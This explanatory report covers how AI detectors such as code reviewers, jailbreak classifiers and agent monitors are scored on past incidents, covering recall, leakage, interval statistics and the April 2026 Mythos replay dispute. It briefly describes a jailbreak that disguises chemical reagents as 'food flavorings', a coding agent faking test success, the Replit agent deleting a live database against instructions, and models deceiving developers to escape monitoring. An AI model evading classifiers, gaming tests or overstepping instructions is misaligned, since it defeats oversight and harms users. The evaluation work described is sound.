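# Testing AI detectors on past incidents: what the score shows about their quality

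## Detectors, incident records and recall

An AI detector is an AI system that reads an input and either flags it as a likely incident or lets it pass. An incident is a harmful or unwanted event, such as a website going down, an assistant leaking a customer's files, or a chatbot explaining how to make a chemical weapon. Developers often judge a detector by running it on incidents they already know about and measuring the percentage it flags. This percentage can be hard to interpret, mainly because developers usually know about only some of the incidents that happened.

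The AI detectors in this report look for incidents. The term "AI detector" is more familiar as a name for software that predicts whether a person or a language model wrote a text. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) mentions research on such software as related to its own work on AI systems that look for misbehaviour.

### What detectors do

The plainest case is code review in software teams, where somebody else usually reads a programmer's change before it goes into a live product. Some companies now give part of that job to AI. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes an AI reviewer that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released in March 2026. When a programmer proposes a change, several AI agents search it for bugs in parallel, check their findings to weed out false alarms, and rank the remaining bugs by severity. The results appear as comments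 on the proposed change, and a human still decides whether to approve it. In one case, the reviewer marked a routine-looking one-line change as critical because it would have broken authentication, the step in which a service checks who is logging in. The team fixed the problem before the change went in, and the engineer said they would not have caught it alone.

A jailbreak is a technique for getting round a language model's safety guardrails so that it gives out harmful information it would otherwise withhold. A jailbreak classifier screens the messages between a user and a chatbot and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, from January 2026, describes how attackers got a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", so that its answer looked innocent to a classifier that checked only the answer. Anthropic's newer system checks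 the answer together with the question. A first stage that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate second stage.

A monitor is a detector that watches the use or behaviour of an AI system, so the jailbreak classifier is also a monitor. Other monitors watch AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or browsing the web. The monitors that Yang and colleagues tested are language models. Each is given a task and another model's solution, sometimes with that model's written reasoning, and is asked whether the solution contains misbehaviour. For instance, a coding agent might insert a command that makes the program quit at once and report success, so that the tests it was supposed to pass never run. A monitor that reads the agent's steps can flag this command, which a person looking only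 at the test result would miss.

### Four boxes and three rates

Every input belongs in one of four boxes, because it either is an incident or is not, and the detector either flags it or lets it pass. Suppose a company put 10,100 code changes into its product last year, and 100 of them broke something for its users. It now runs a code reviewer over all 10,100. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

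| | Incident | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 100 | 160 |
| Let pass | 40 | 9,900 | 9,940 |
| Total | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 |

Recall is the share of all real incidents that the detector flags. Here it is 60 out of 100, or 60%. Some researchers, including Yang and colleagues, instead report the share that the detector misses. They call this the miss rate, and in this case it is 40%.

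The false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags, which here is 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are real incidents, so it is calculated across the top row rather than down a column. Here it is 60 out of 160, or 37.5%. Most of the flags an engineer checks will therefore be false alarms, even though this reviewer flags only 1% of harmless changes.

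If the kind of input stays the same, a change in how common incidents are affects precision but not recall or the false alarm rate. If only 10 changes had broken something, a reviewer with the same recall and false alarm rate would have flagged 6 of them and the same 100 harmless changes, so its precision would have been below 6%. This situation is typical because serious incidents are usually rare.

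Overall accuracy, the most obvious summary, is also misleading when few changes should be flagged. The reviewer in the table judges 9,960 of 10,100 changes correctly, or 98.6%. A reviewer that never flagged anything would be useless, yet it would judge 10,000 correctly, or 99%.

A detector can reach 100% recall by flagging everything, so high recall alone doesn't show that a detector is good. When Yang and colleagues compared 22 language models as monitors, the models that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation between the two rates was −0.54). They also gave one small model extra training on examples of sycophancy, in which a model changes its answer to suit the user or a misleading hint. The retrained monitor missed very little in almost every category of misbehaviour, but it also flagged between 64% and 93% of the harmless samples, depending on the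 category.

Companies often publish figures that cover only one or two boxes. Anthropic reports that its newer jailbreak system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real traffic. This false alarm rate is low, but it would still mean 500 wrong refusals in a million harmless queries. Anthropic also reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of its code reviewer's findings as incorrect. This is close to a measure of precision, but it counts individual findings rather than whole code changes, and a finding that an engineer ignored without marking it counts in the reviewer's favour. Neither figure gives any information about recall.

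Recall is hard to measure because its denominator is every real incident, including those the detector missed. Yang and colleagues could calculate it because they built their own test set of 1,505 samples of misbehaviour, each with a harmless counterpart, and so knew the right answer for all 3,010. (Half the samples are misbehaviour, so precision measured on such a set would be a poor guide to precision on real traffic, where misbehaviour is much scarcer.) A company reviewing its own history has only a list of recorded incidents, which may not include every real one.

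### Incident records

An incident record lists only those past harmful or unwanted events that somebody both noticed and wrote down.

A company's own engineers often write its incident reports. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a month of complaints about its coding tool to three separate changes, one of which contained a bug. The tool was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but it kept clearing it at every turn, which made the model seem forgetful and repeat itself. Human and automated code review and several layers of testing had all missed the bug. Users noticed the symptoms, but the company's internal use and evaluations did not at first reproduce them, and the engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. They then ran their AI code reviewer on the changes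 at fault. The reviewer found the bug when it used the newer Claude Opus 4.7 model and had access to the other code it needed for context, but not when it used the older Opus 4.6. This was a small test on a past incident, and one bug is far too few to calculate what percentage of bugs the reviewer would catch.

People often notice incidents that automated monitors miss. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. If those services had compiled their record from automated alerts alone, it might have been more than a third shorter.

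Outsiders rarely get to read a company's internal record, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that they therefore cannot analyse it or hold the developer to account. They have public lists instead, which draw heavily on the news. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains. As of March 2026 it held 5,499 reports on 1,366 distinct incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Several reports often describe the same incident, so anyone who computes a score has to decide whether to divide by the number of reports or the number of incidents.

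A newer list, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), covers only AI agents. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, from security advisories to court records, and found 602 candidates, which they reduced to 487 records by merging duplicates. Each record has a permanent identifier, a link to a source, a supporting word-for-word quotation, and labels for details such as who or what acted, how the event became public and whether anyone was harmed. If the source doesn't give a detail, its label is "unknown".

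The label for harm matters because only 184 of the 487 records, or 38%, involve harm to a real party. One record concerns a coding agent on the Replit platform that reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. Another concerns a specially written email that could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant give away private data. Researchers demonstrated that attack, but no source documented a customer harmed by it. If a detector flagged half of the registry, a reader could not tell from that percentage alone whether it had caught many real accidents or hardly any.

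Lawmakers and international bodies also differ on what counts as an incident. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AI Incident Database accepts near misses, while the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event that leads to harm. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" within 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm, and excludes near misses. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, covers some events that have not yet hurt anyone, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Few of these official reports will reach the public. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, note that the European authorities have no mandate to pool or publish the reports they receive, and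 that the Californian law requires no public disclosure. The same year's events could therefore produce several quite different records, and a detector would get a different score on each.

### Retrospective recall

Retrospective recall is the share of recorded incidents that a detector flags when run on them afterwards. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, contains a typical example. The company looked back at the bugs that had caused incidents on its chatbot site, claude.ai, and found that its AI reviewer would have flagged about one in three of them before they went live if it had read every code change. This figure covers only the bugs behind incidents that Anthropic knew of.

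Ordinary recall divides by everything that happened, and the invented company shows how far apart the two can be. Of its 100 harmful changes, suppose that users complained loudly enough about 40 for an engineer to write them up. The reviewer flags 32 of those 40, so its retrospective recall is 80%. It flags only 28 of the 60 that nobody wrote up, or 47%, and its recall over all 100 is the same 60% as before. In general, if *c* is the share of real incidents that entered the record, then

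recall = *c* × (retrospective recall) + (1 − *c*) × (recall on unrecorded incidents).

With the numbers above, that is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 47%, which comes to 60%. The company can measure only the retrospective recall on the right-hand side. The two kinds of recall are equal only if the record is complete or the detector does equally well on recorded and unrecorded incidents.

A detector's score on past incidents can also be too low. A record made up of bugs that had slipped past every reviewer and test, like the one in Anthropic's coding tool, may well contain harder cases than average.

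An incomplete record also distorts the other rates. When the company checks its reviewer's 160 flags against the record, it finds 32 matches and 128 apparent false alarms. But 28 of those 128 are real incidents missing from the record. The company therefore calculates a precision of 20% instead of the true 37.5%, and it won't find the error until someone investigates the flags one by one.

The 80% may also be unreliable even as a measure of performance on the record. Because the incidents are in the past, the model may have been trained on text that describes the bug and its repair, and the detector may be reproducing the answer from that text. This is one form of leakage, in which information about the test incidents reaches the detector.

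The record may also be a poor sample of incidents. Mengesha and colleagues observe that news-based lists favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow or diffuse harm. A detector that is good at catching dramatic events will therefore score higher on these lists than it would on a representative sample.

Finally, nobody knows how many incidents are missing from the record, so nobody can count the missed cases, the real incidents that the detector failed to flag. Merging duplicate reports does not help because, as Kumar and colleagues say of their own registry, duplicates cannot show how many events people never disclosed or never found. We know the invented company had 100 harmful changes only because we set that number in the example, whereas a real company would know only about the 40.

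## Choosing the claim the score is meant to support

How good a score is as evidence depends on the claim it is meant to support. A company that doesn't know how many incidents are missing from its record can't calculate recall from retrospective recall, but it may not need to. If a team wants to know whether an AI reviewer would improve its existing checks, that is a narrower question, and past incidents can provide much of the answer. Anthropic and the software company Datadog have both tested AI code reviewers on past incidents, and in each case outsiders have one percentage and little else to interpret.

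### Two published tests

Anthropic estimated that its AI reviewer would have flagged about a third of the bugs behind claude.ai incidents. The estimate comes from an essay about how much AI already speeds up the company's own work. The essay says the programmers who wrote the faulty code are among the best in the world in their field, and presents the result as a sign that Claude now catches mistakes they missed.

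The essay doesn't give the number of incidents, the period they came from or the rule for including them. It also doesn't explain who decided that the reviewer had caught a bug, which is hard to judge fairly once everybody knows the answer, and it gives no count of false alarms. The nearest figures come from the launch of Anthropic's Code Review product and describe everyday use inside the company. The product reported problems in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes shorter than 50 lines. When a reviewer comments this often, its score depends heavily on what counts as a catch. If any comment on the change that caused an incident counted, the reviewer could score about 84% on large changes without finding any of the bugs responsible. Anthropic's wording suggests a stricter standard, but the essay doesn't state one.

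Datadog sells software for monitoring computer systems. According to OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026), its engineers reconstructed code changes that had passed review and then contributed to incidents. They ran Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on each change as if it were part of the original review, then asked the engineers who had owned those incidents whether Codex's comments would have made a difference. They said yes in "more than 10 cases, or roughly 22%" of the incidents, and no other tool that Datadog tried did as well.

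This account discloses more about the procedure than Anthropic's, but it too has large gaps. It doesn't give the total number of incidents. If "more than 10" means 11, there were about 50, but that is an inference. It also leaves out how Datadog chose the incidents, how many useless comments came with the useful ones, and what the rival tools were and how they scored. Datadog had earlier let Codex review every change in one of its largest repositories while engineers gave its comments a thumbs up or down, but OpenAI doesn't report how many of each they gave. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to publish a test that its own product won.

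Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, tested AI reviewers at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. From the records of four code repositories, they collected every faulty change since 2021 that had caused a problem visible to users and been formally logged. This gave 45 faults, all of which had cost the company money. For each fault they prepared a reference comment with the faulty lines, the root cause and a suggested fix. The set-up that caught the most faults found 19 of the 45 (42%), but on average 91% of its comments on a change were irrelevant or wrong. Another set-up lowered that share to 75% but caught only 9 faults (20%).

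The researchers used language models from 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to current reviewers. Readers can see exactly what the researchers counted. But they replayed only faulty changes, so the test gives no false alarm rate, which would require harmless changes as well.

### Five claims

Someone who reads that a reviewer caught 22% of past incidents might take the figure as support for any of these claims:

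| Claim about the detector | What the test needs |
|---|---|
| It recognises this known kind of failure | A faithful replay of a few clear examples |
| It beats another detector on the same list | Results for both detectors on the same incidents, with the same information and a count of false alarms for each |
| It would have added to the safeguards then in place | Incidents that got past those safeguards, and evidence that somebody would have acted on the flag |
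| It catches most incidents that occur | A complete record or a representative sample, including incidents that nobody noticed at the time |
| It will catch future incidents | A forward test, in which the developer freezes the detector and scores it only on incidents that happen later |

Anthropic's April 2026 test on the bug in its coding tool supports the claim about recognising a known failure and hardly anything else. The test was still useful, even with only one case. Opus 4.7 had found the bug when given access to related code, so Anthropic started giving its reviewer additional repositories to read.

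Comparing two detectors on the same list is easier than measuring either one, because some distortions, such as unusually hard bugs, affect both. Leakage may affect only one, since one model may have seen the incidents in training and the other not. The comparison can still rest on very few cases. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes the standard method for paired results, which takes the difference between the two systems on each case. That difference is zero when both succeed or both fail. Suppose Codex caught 11 incidents and a rival caught 8, with 7 caught by both. Only five incidents then separate the tools, four that only Codex caught and one that only the rival caught. If the tools were equally good, Codex would still do at least this well on those five about 19% of the time. Datadog also tried several tools, and the top scorer in a group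 is more likely than the others to have been lucky.

An incident record is much better suited to showing that an AI reviewer adds something to a company's existing checks than that it catches most incidents. Every change behind a recorded incident got past the checks in place at the time, so the record is roughly a list of those checks' failures. If the AI reviewer catches some of them, it adds something the existing checks lacked, however many other incidents went unrecorded. To claim that it catches most incidents, the company would also need to know about the unrecorded ones. If the company hopes to replace its human reviewers, it would also need to know about the bugs they had already stopped.

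Figures from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) show the difference. The paper's benchmark, CRBugBench, includes 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers caught about half of these before the change went in, and people discovered the other half only afterwards. The best AI reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that humans had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, counting only its five top-ranked comments. Out of 100 such bugs, the humans therefore caught 50, the AI caught 72, and the two together caught 82. The researchers chose similar numbers of bugs for the two groups, so the 50 does not measure human skill. Adding the AI catches 32 more bugs, all from the half that the humans had missed. A company with a record of only the missed bugs could calculate this gain correctly, but it would estimate that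 the AI catches 64% of all known bugs instead of 72%.

Gao, Bird and Barr (2017), in *To Type or Not to Type*, tested two type checkers on past bugs. Type checkers are conventional programs that look for mismatched kinds of data, such as text where the code needs a number. The researchers drew 400 repaired bugs at random from public JavaScript projects, restored the code to its state just before each repair, added the labels that the checkers rely on, and recorded whether each checker reported an error. Each caught 15%. The researchers regarded this as an underestimate of what type checkers can do, because the bugs had usually survived testing and review already. But they recommended such "what-if" experiments to people deciding whether to adopt a tool, who mainly want to know what it would add.

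A flag adds nothing if nobody acts on it. Datadog's engineers had often ignored earlier AI review tools because the suggestions were shallow or noisy, and one experienced reviewer told Lu and colleagues in an interview that "even one false positive can erode trust". Datadog tried to account for this by asking engineers whether the comments would have made a difference. But an engineer who knows that a comment concerns a real outage will probably take it more seriously than one who sees it among dozens of others.

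Predicting performance on future incidents is even harder, because the code changes and so do the people or models writing it. On CRBugBench, scores fell by up to 25.5% when the researchers moved from open-source projects to a large company's private code. One reason is that only 23% of the private bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% of the open-source ones. A similar shift could happen within one company over time. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code being added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Many of the older claude.ai incidents may therefore come from human mistakes, but in future the reviewer will mostly check code that a similar model wrote, and it may share some of that model's blind spots. The detector also changes. The average score on CRBugBench rose from 47.7% with Opus 4.6 to 71.9%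 with Opus 5 within five months, so a company's past score may be too low for the model it runs today.

*Autonomous Code Review* (2026) is a good example of a modest conclusion from a modest test. The experiment used 12 GitHub issues from an already exposed set to check whether a review by another company's AI model helped a coding agent's work pass hidden tests. The review changed no outcome in the 40 completed runs, with the same four passing before and after it. The paper limits its conclusion to one simulated system and one fixed set of tasks, and explicitly does not conclude that AI review is useless. For the wider question of whether AI review helps, it recommends a prospective comparison that includes human reviewers.

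### The case for replaying past incidents

Past incidents are real failures, so testers don't have to guess what a realistic one looks like. Most earlier benchmarks for code review scored an AI by how closely its comments matched those of human reviewers. Yang, He and colleagues object that human comments are often nitpicks and that an AI may raise valid points the humans missed. A bug that someone later confirmed and fixed is a more reliable standard than agreement with reviewers' comments.

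Past incidents also had real consequences. Kuaishou's internal reports for 2022 attributed 30% of the most severe incidents, those that cost more than $350,000, to basic faults that inadequate reviews had let through. A reviewer that catches such faults is more useful than one that finds the same number of poorly named variables, but many benchmarks would give both the same score.

Finally, replaying past incidents is cheap. On CRBugBench the best reviewer cost $2.97 per change and took about ten minutes, so replaying 50 incidents would cost roughly $150 in model use. Reconstructing the incidents takes more effort, because it is easy to blame the wrong change for a bug. After weeks of refining their filters, the CRBugBench researchers checked 40 of their tasks and judged 37 to be valid. A company that investigates its incidents properly will already have done much of this work and can have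 an answer within days. Testing the detector on 50 new incidents as they happen might take years, and the company would have to suffer all 50.

### What a catch or a miss is worth

The strength of a good score as evidence depends on how easily a poor detector could have achieved it. Suppose that a good detector catches 90% of incidents of some kind and a poor one catches 30%. A new detector, which must be one or the other, catches 4 out of 4. A good detector would do this with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and a poor one with probability 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. The ratio of the two probabilities is

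(0.9 / 0.3)⁴ = 3⁴ = 81,

so the result favours the good detector by 81 to 1. Someone who had previously seen only a 10% chance that the detector was good should now put it at 90%.

This calculation assumes that leakage doesn't help a poor detector. If leakage lets it catch 90% of familiar cases, it is as likely as the good detector to catch all four. The ratio then falls to 1, and a perfect score doesn't help distinguish a good detector from a poor one.

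Even a suspicion of leakage greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all the test incidents leaked, and that leakage would have this effect. The poor detector's chance of catching all four rises from 0.8% to about 7.3%, which reduces the ratio from 81 to 9. Adding incidents from the same source would hardly help, because the ratio can never exceed 10, even if the detector catches every one. A developer in this position would do better to investigate the possible leakage than to add a hundred more incidents.

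Failing on known incidents is usually more informative than passing, because leakage, generous judging and a loose definition of a catch all make the test easier to pass. Suppose leakage raises the poor detector's catch rate on familiar cases to 90% and the good one's to 99%. A catch is then only 1.1 times as likely from the good detector as from the poor one, but a miss is 10 times as likely from the poor one.

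Four older review tools clearly failed in the Kuaishou test. When Lu and colleagues ran them on the 45 faults, two caught one fault each and the other two caught none. A tool able to catch 6.4% of such faults would have only a 5% chance of missing all 45. The company could reject these tools for this kind of fault without running a forward test.

A detector can miss a bug for reasons other than poor quality, and a developer should check for them before rejecting it. The bugs on the list may be harder to detect than average, or the replay may have left out something the detector would have had in real use, such as the additional repositories that Anthropic's reviewer needed.

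### How much a short list can show

Even without leakage, a detector may do well on a short list by luck. Suppose it catches all *n* incidents in a random sample. If its true recall on incidents of that kind is *r*, the probability of a perfect score is *r*ⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the recall at which this probability falls to 5%. Solving *r*ⁿ = 0.05 gives

lower bound = 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Incidents caught | Lower bound on recall |
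|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% |
| 4 of 4 | 47% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 29 of 29 | 90% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

A detector that catches 4 out of 4 past incidents could still miss half of all such incidents. The single bug that Opus 4.7 found gives a lower bound on recall of only 5%, at 95% confidence. To claim a recall of at least 90% with the same confidence, a developer needs 29 catches without a miss.

When a detector misses some of the incidents, developers often calculate a 95% interval as *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share caught. This formula works badly on short lists. For 4 out of 4 it gives 100% plus or minus zero, as if there were no uncertainty at all. Bowyer and colleagues tested it on simulated evaluations in which they knew the true success rate. Even with 100 cases, intervals that should have contained the truth 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and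 the problem was worse with fewer cases. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

A third option, the Clopper-Pearson interval, is exact, but they found it wider than necessary. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which compares several methods on small samples, also recommends the Wilson interval for results that are either right or wrong.

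For 11 catches out of 50, the likely size of Datadog's test, the Wilson interval runs from about 13% to 35%, so Codex might catch one in eight such incidents or more than one in three. Calculating an interval for Anthropic's "roughly a third" requires the number of bugs caught and the number tested, which Anthropic hasn't published. For 3 bugs out of 9, the interval would be 12% to 65%, and for 100 out of 300, it would be 28% to 39%.

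These formulas assume that the incidents are independent. Five outages caused by the same faulty component are closer to one case than to five, and the 48 planned runs on 12 issues in *Autonomous Code Review* are not 48 separate tests. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions in related groups, the ordinary intervals were again unreliable on small samples, and so were intervals with a standard correction for grouping. The formulas also account only for chance in which incidents were on the list. Datadog's interval would still be 13% to 35% if Codex had seen half of the incidents in training.

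## Replaying the incidents without hindsight and counting false alarms

Catching many past incidents is weak evidence of a detector's quality if the test inputs pointed it to the answers, or if it would have flagged harmless inputs just as readily. Both problems are common in replays, where a tester runs a detector on a reconstruction of the information available when a past incident happened. The tester already knows what went wrong, and this can easily affect the input, the scoring and the judging.

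### The replay procedure

The tester first rebuilds the input as it stood at the time. For a code reviewer, this means the proposed change and the surrounding code, which is roughly what Datadog reconstructed for its past outages. The surrounding code can matter as much as the change. *Antaeus* (Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in libvirt, a toolkit for managing virtual machines. One function let users with read-only permission change a timeout setting. Every line of the function is correct on its own, and the missing permission check is noticeable only when the function is compared with similar ones in libvirt that have the check. A detector that sees only this function has little chance of noticing the flaw. But if somebody who knows the answer adds a few of those similar functions to the input, the test becomes too easy. The fairest input is whatever the detector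 would collect for itself in real use.

The next step is to remove anything that people learned afterwards, such as tests written during the repair, links to the incident report, or the user's complaint at the end of a transcript. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, had to do this even with artificial test programs, because some contained comments marking the flaw and functions with revealing names. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, tested AI agents on known security flaws and switched off internet search so the agents couldn't look the flaws up. What a model learned in training is harder to remove. Choosing what to show the detector also relies on later knowledge, because before an incident nobody knows which of several thousand files to look at.

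The tester then chooses the unit to score. For an AI agent, this could be a single action, a whole transcript or an incident, which may span many transcripts. Suppose a record holds 10 incidents spread over 100 transcripts, and 91 of those transcripts belong to one long-running incident. A monitor that flags only those 91 catches 91% of the transcripts but only 10% of the incidents. The unit also affects the false alarm rate. If a monitor flags 0.1% of harmless actions and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 18% of harmless transcripts that contain 200 actions each (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18).

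Evaluators have to write down what counts as a catch before the detector runs, because afterwards it is tempting to accept anything close. When Lu, Zhao and colleagues tested ten models on 114 real flaws and their repaired versions, 30.3% of the correct verdicts came with a wrong explanation. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly labeled a function vulnerable but identified the wrong line as the cause and described the line with the real flaw as good practice. A programmer who followed this advice would have left the bug in place, so a code reviewer should get credit only for identifying the right cause. The standard could be looser for a monitor that only passes suspicious transcripts to a human, who may find the real problem even if the monitor gave a bad reason.

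A correct flag can still come too late. A monitor that flagged the Replit agent only after it had deleted the live database would have detected the incident without preventing it. The tester should record when the first flag appeared and the last moment when someone could have stepped in. If reviewers usually take an hour to reach a flag, one that appears ten minutes before the damage counts as a miss for prevention, although it may help with the clean-up.

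Language models can give different answers to the same input, so each incident needs several runs. A detector that catches an incident in 2 out of 8 runs has a 25% success rate on it, and counting the incident as caught overstates the result. If the company plans to run the detector three times in real use and act on any flag, the replay should do the same and count the false alarms from all three runs.

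Finally, whoever judges the detector's comments should not know which inputs were incidents. The tester can mix comments on incidents with comments on harmless inputs and ask the judge whether each one reports a particular fault, without revealing whether the input contains it. Researchers often skip this step. In *From SFT to RL* (2026), for example, the AI judge's instructions reveal whether the code is vulnerable or repaired, which might make the judge more lenient toward a vague comment on vulnerable code.

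### Hints in the April 2026 dispute

In April 2026 several companies replayed the same few software flaws and reached very different conclusions, largely because they gave the models different amounts of help.

Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The flaws it found included a 17-year-old one in the FreeBSD operating system. A function in FreeBSD's file-sharing service copied up to 400 bytes of login data from the network into a space with only 96 bytes left, without checking the length. An attacker could use the overflow to take complete control of the machine.

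In Anthropic's searches, described in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), each copy of the model worked in a container without internet access, where it could read and run the program. The researchers essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability and gave it a particular file to focus on, starting with the files the model had ranked as most promising. In OpenBSD, an operating system, they needed about a thousand runs, costing just under $20,000 in total, to find a subtle 27-year-old flaw and several dozen lesser problems. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but they say that number "only makes sense with full hindsight".

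AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing security flaws, soon argued that much cheaper models could do a lot of the same work. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, reports giving eight models only the vulnerable FreeBSD function and explaining that it handled login data from the network and that the incoming packet set the length. All eight found the flaw. On the OpenBSD flaw, only one of eight recovered the full explanation, even with a strong hint. That flaw arises when the code compares two sequence numbers that are very far apart and gets the wrong answer. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a critical review of the dispute, points out that AISLE told the models in its prompt to consider how the comparison behaves when the numbers wrap around.

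Fort listed these hints among his caveats and called the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that AISLE had replicated many of Anthropic's examples with smaller, cheaper models, but its sentence about the replication didn't mention the hints.

In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested how much the narrowing mattered. Five models each made eight attempts to find the flaw in the whole file, then eight more with only the vulnerable function. Four of the models named the right function as their main finding in 2 of 32 whole-file runs and 31 of 32 function-only runs. These counts exclude the fifth, DeepSeek R1, because Semgrep's text and tables disagree about it.

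Two other tests fell between these extremes. In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Vidoc Security had a model divide the file into sections, and separate agents then examined each section with access to the rest of the code. In a follow-up, *System Over Model*, Fort ran six models on the whole file inside a purpose-built scanning tool.

| What the model received | Tester | Runs that found the FreeBSD flaw |
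|---|---|---|
| Whole file, plain prompt | Semgrep | 2 of 32 |
| Whole file, inside a scanning tool | Fort | 13 of 18 |
| Sections of the file chosen by the model, with access to the other code | Vidoc Security | 6 of 6 |
| Vulnerable function only | Semgrep | 31 of 32 |
| Vulnerable function and an explanation of where its data came from | Fort | 8 of 8 |

The two Semgrep rows are the cleanest comparison because the models were the same. The other rows differ in models, prompts and scoring, so they give only a rough idea of how much each kind of help mattered. Even giving the models the whole file narrowed the search greatly, since the file has 1,653 lines and the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, has about 7.5 million. Semgrep's prompt also asked the models to find "the vulnerability in this file", which revealed that there was one.

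Semgrep's function-only score of 31 out of 32 is less impressive than it looks, because a model that sees only one function can hardly name the wrong one. If a model must also explain how the data gets past the existing length limit, that score falls to 22, while the whole-file score stays at 2. Semgrep's strictest grade also required the exact size of the overflow or the constant behind it, which no run gave in either condition. Semgrep could therefore say that no model had fully found the flaw, even though its tables show that three of the four models nearly always recognised how it worked once they saw the right function.

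The OpenBSD runs show why somebody should read the answers. One DeepSeek R1 response automatically received full marks because it contained all the required keywords, but it concluded that the code was safe. Semgrep noticed this and marked the response as a miss in a footnote.

AISLE was right that small models could recognise the FreeBSD flaw once somebody had narrowed the search, but much of their success came from that narrowing, as Semgrep pointed out. Vidoc's result suggests that models can do some of the narrowing themselves, at least within a file, since the model planned the sections itself. But the flaw was in section 30 of 42, and Vidoc doesn't report how many false alarms came from the other 41. Its two models also did less well on harder flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none, and neither fully identified the flaws in two other programs.

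All three companies sell security products, and their conclusions suited their businesses. AISLE concluded that the system around the model matters more than the model, while Semgrep recommended combining models with conventional filtering of the code.

### Why AISLE's tool did better on the same file

In the two whole-file tests, GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw in all 3 runs with AISLE's tool but in only 2 of 8 runs with Semgrep's plain prompt.

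AISLE's tool gives the model much more guidance. The model first writes a security briefing on the file, which covers where outside data enters and which memory areas have a fixed size. In a second call, it uses this briefing and a set of worked examples to search for flaws. In further calls, it tries to refute each finding and can search the rest of the code for evidence. Fort tuned the prompts to memory errors in C and C++ code. The FreeBSD flaw is a memory error in which outside data overflows a fixed-size area, so both the briefing and the examples steer the model towards it. The tool isn't given the flaw's location, but its developer built it after studying this flaw.

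The scoring also differed. Fort appears to count a run as a success if any surviving finding describes the flaw, whereas Semgrep required the main finding to be the right function. Opus 4.6 named the right function in 7 of its 8 whole-file runs, but never as the main finding. If Semgrep had accepted these secondary mentions, its total would have been 10 of 32 instead of 2.

A replay can fairly include guidance that the detector will also have in real use. Li and colleagues gave two coding agents a list of each project's own functions for reserving and releasing memory. Recall on 50 known memory leaks rose from 68% to 90% for OpenAI's Codex and from 80% to 96% for Anthropic's Claude Code. A company could compile such a list for its own code without knowing about any particular leak, so supplying it in a replay would be fair.

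A replay score therefore measures a model and its surrounding tool together. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) measured recall on 144 flaws that human reviewers had confirmed, all of a kind that lets users reach other people's data. One model's recall varied by a factor of 6.5 across three tools. Semgrep also found that its rule for matching reports to known flaws had affected the results enough to justify rerunning the tests.

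Fort's follow-up also included 15 flaws that AISLE had previously found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The tool reliably detected only a handful, and Fort published run-by-run results for one, which he chose because detection was most reliable there. The six models found it in 11 of 18 runs, or 61%. If the tool did equally well on five flaws and missed the other ten, its recall over all 15 would be about 20%. Fort is open about the selection and says the tool would probably miss many of AISLE's finds, but a reader who saw only the published results for that one flaw would greatly overestimate the tool's recall.

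### Harmless twins

A harmless twin is an input that matches an incident as closely as possible but lacks the fault. For a software flaw, the obvious twin is the repaired code. A detector that flags everything scores 100% on the incidents, however carefully the tester removed the hints, but it also flags every twin.

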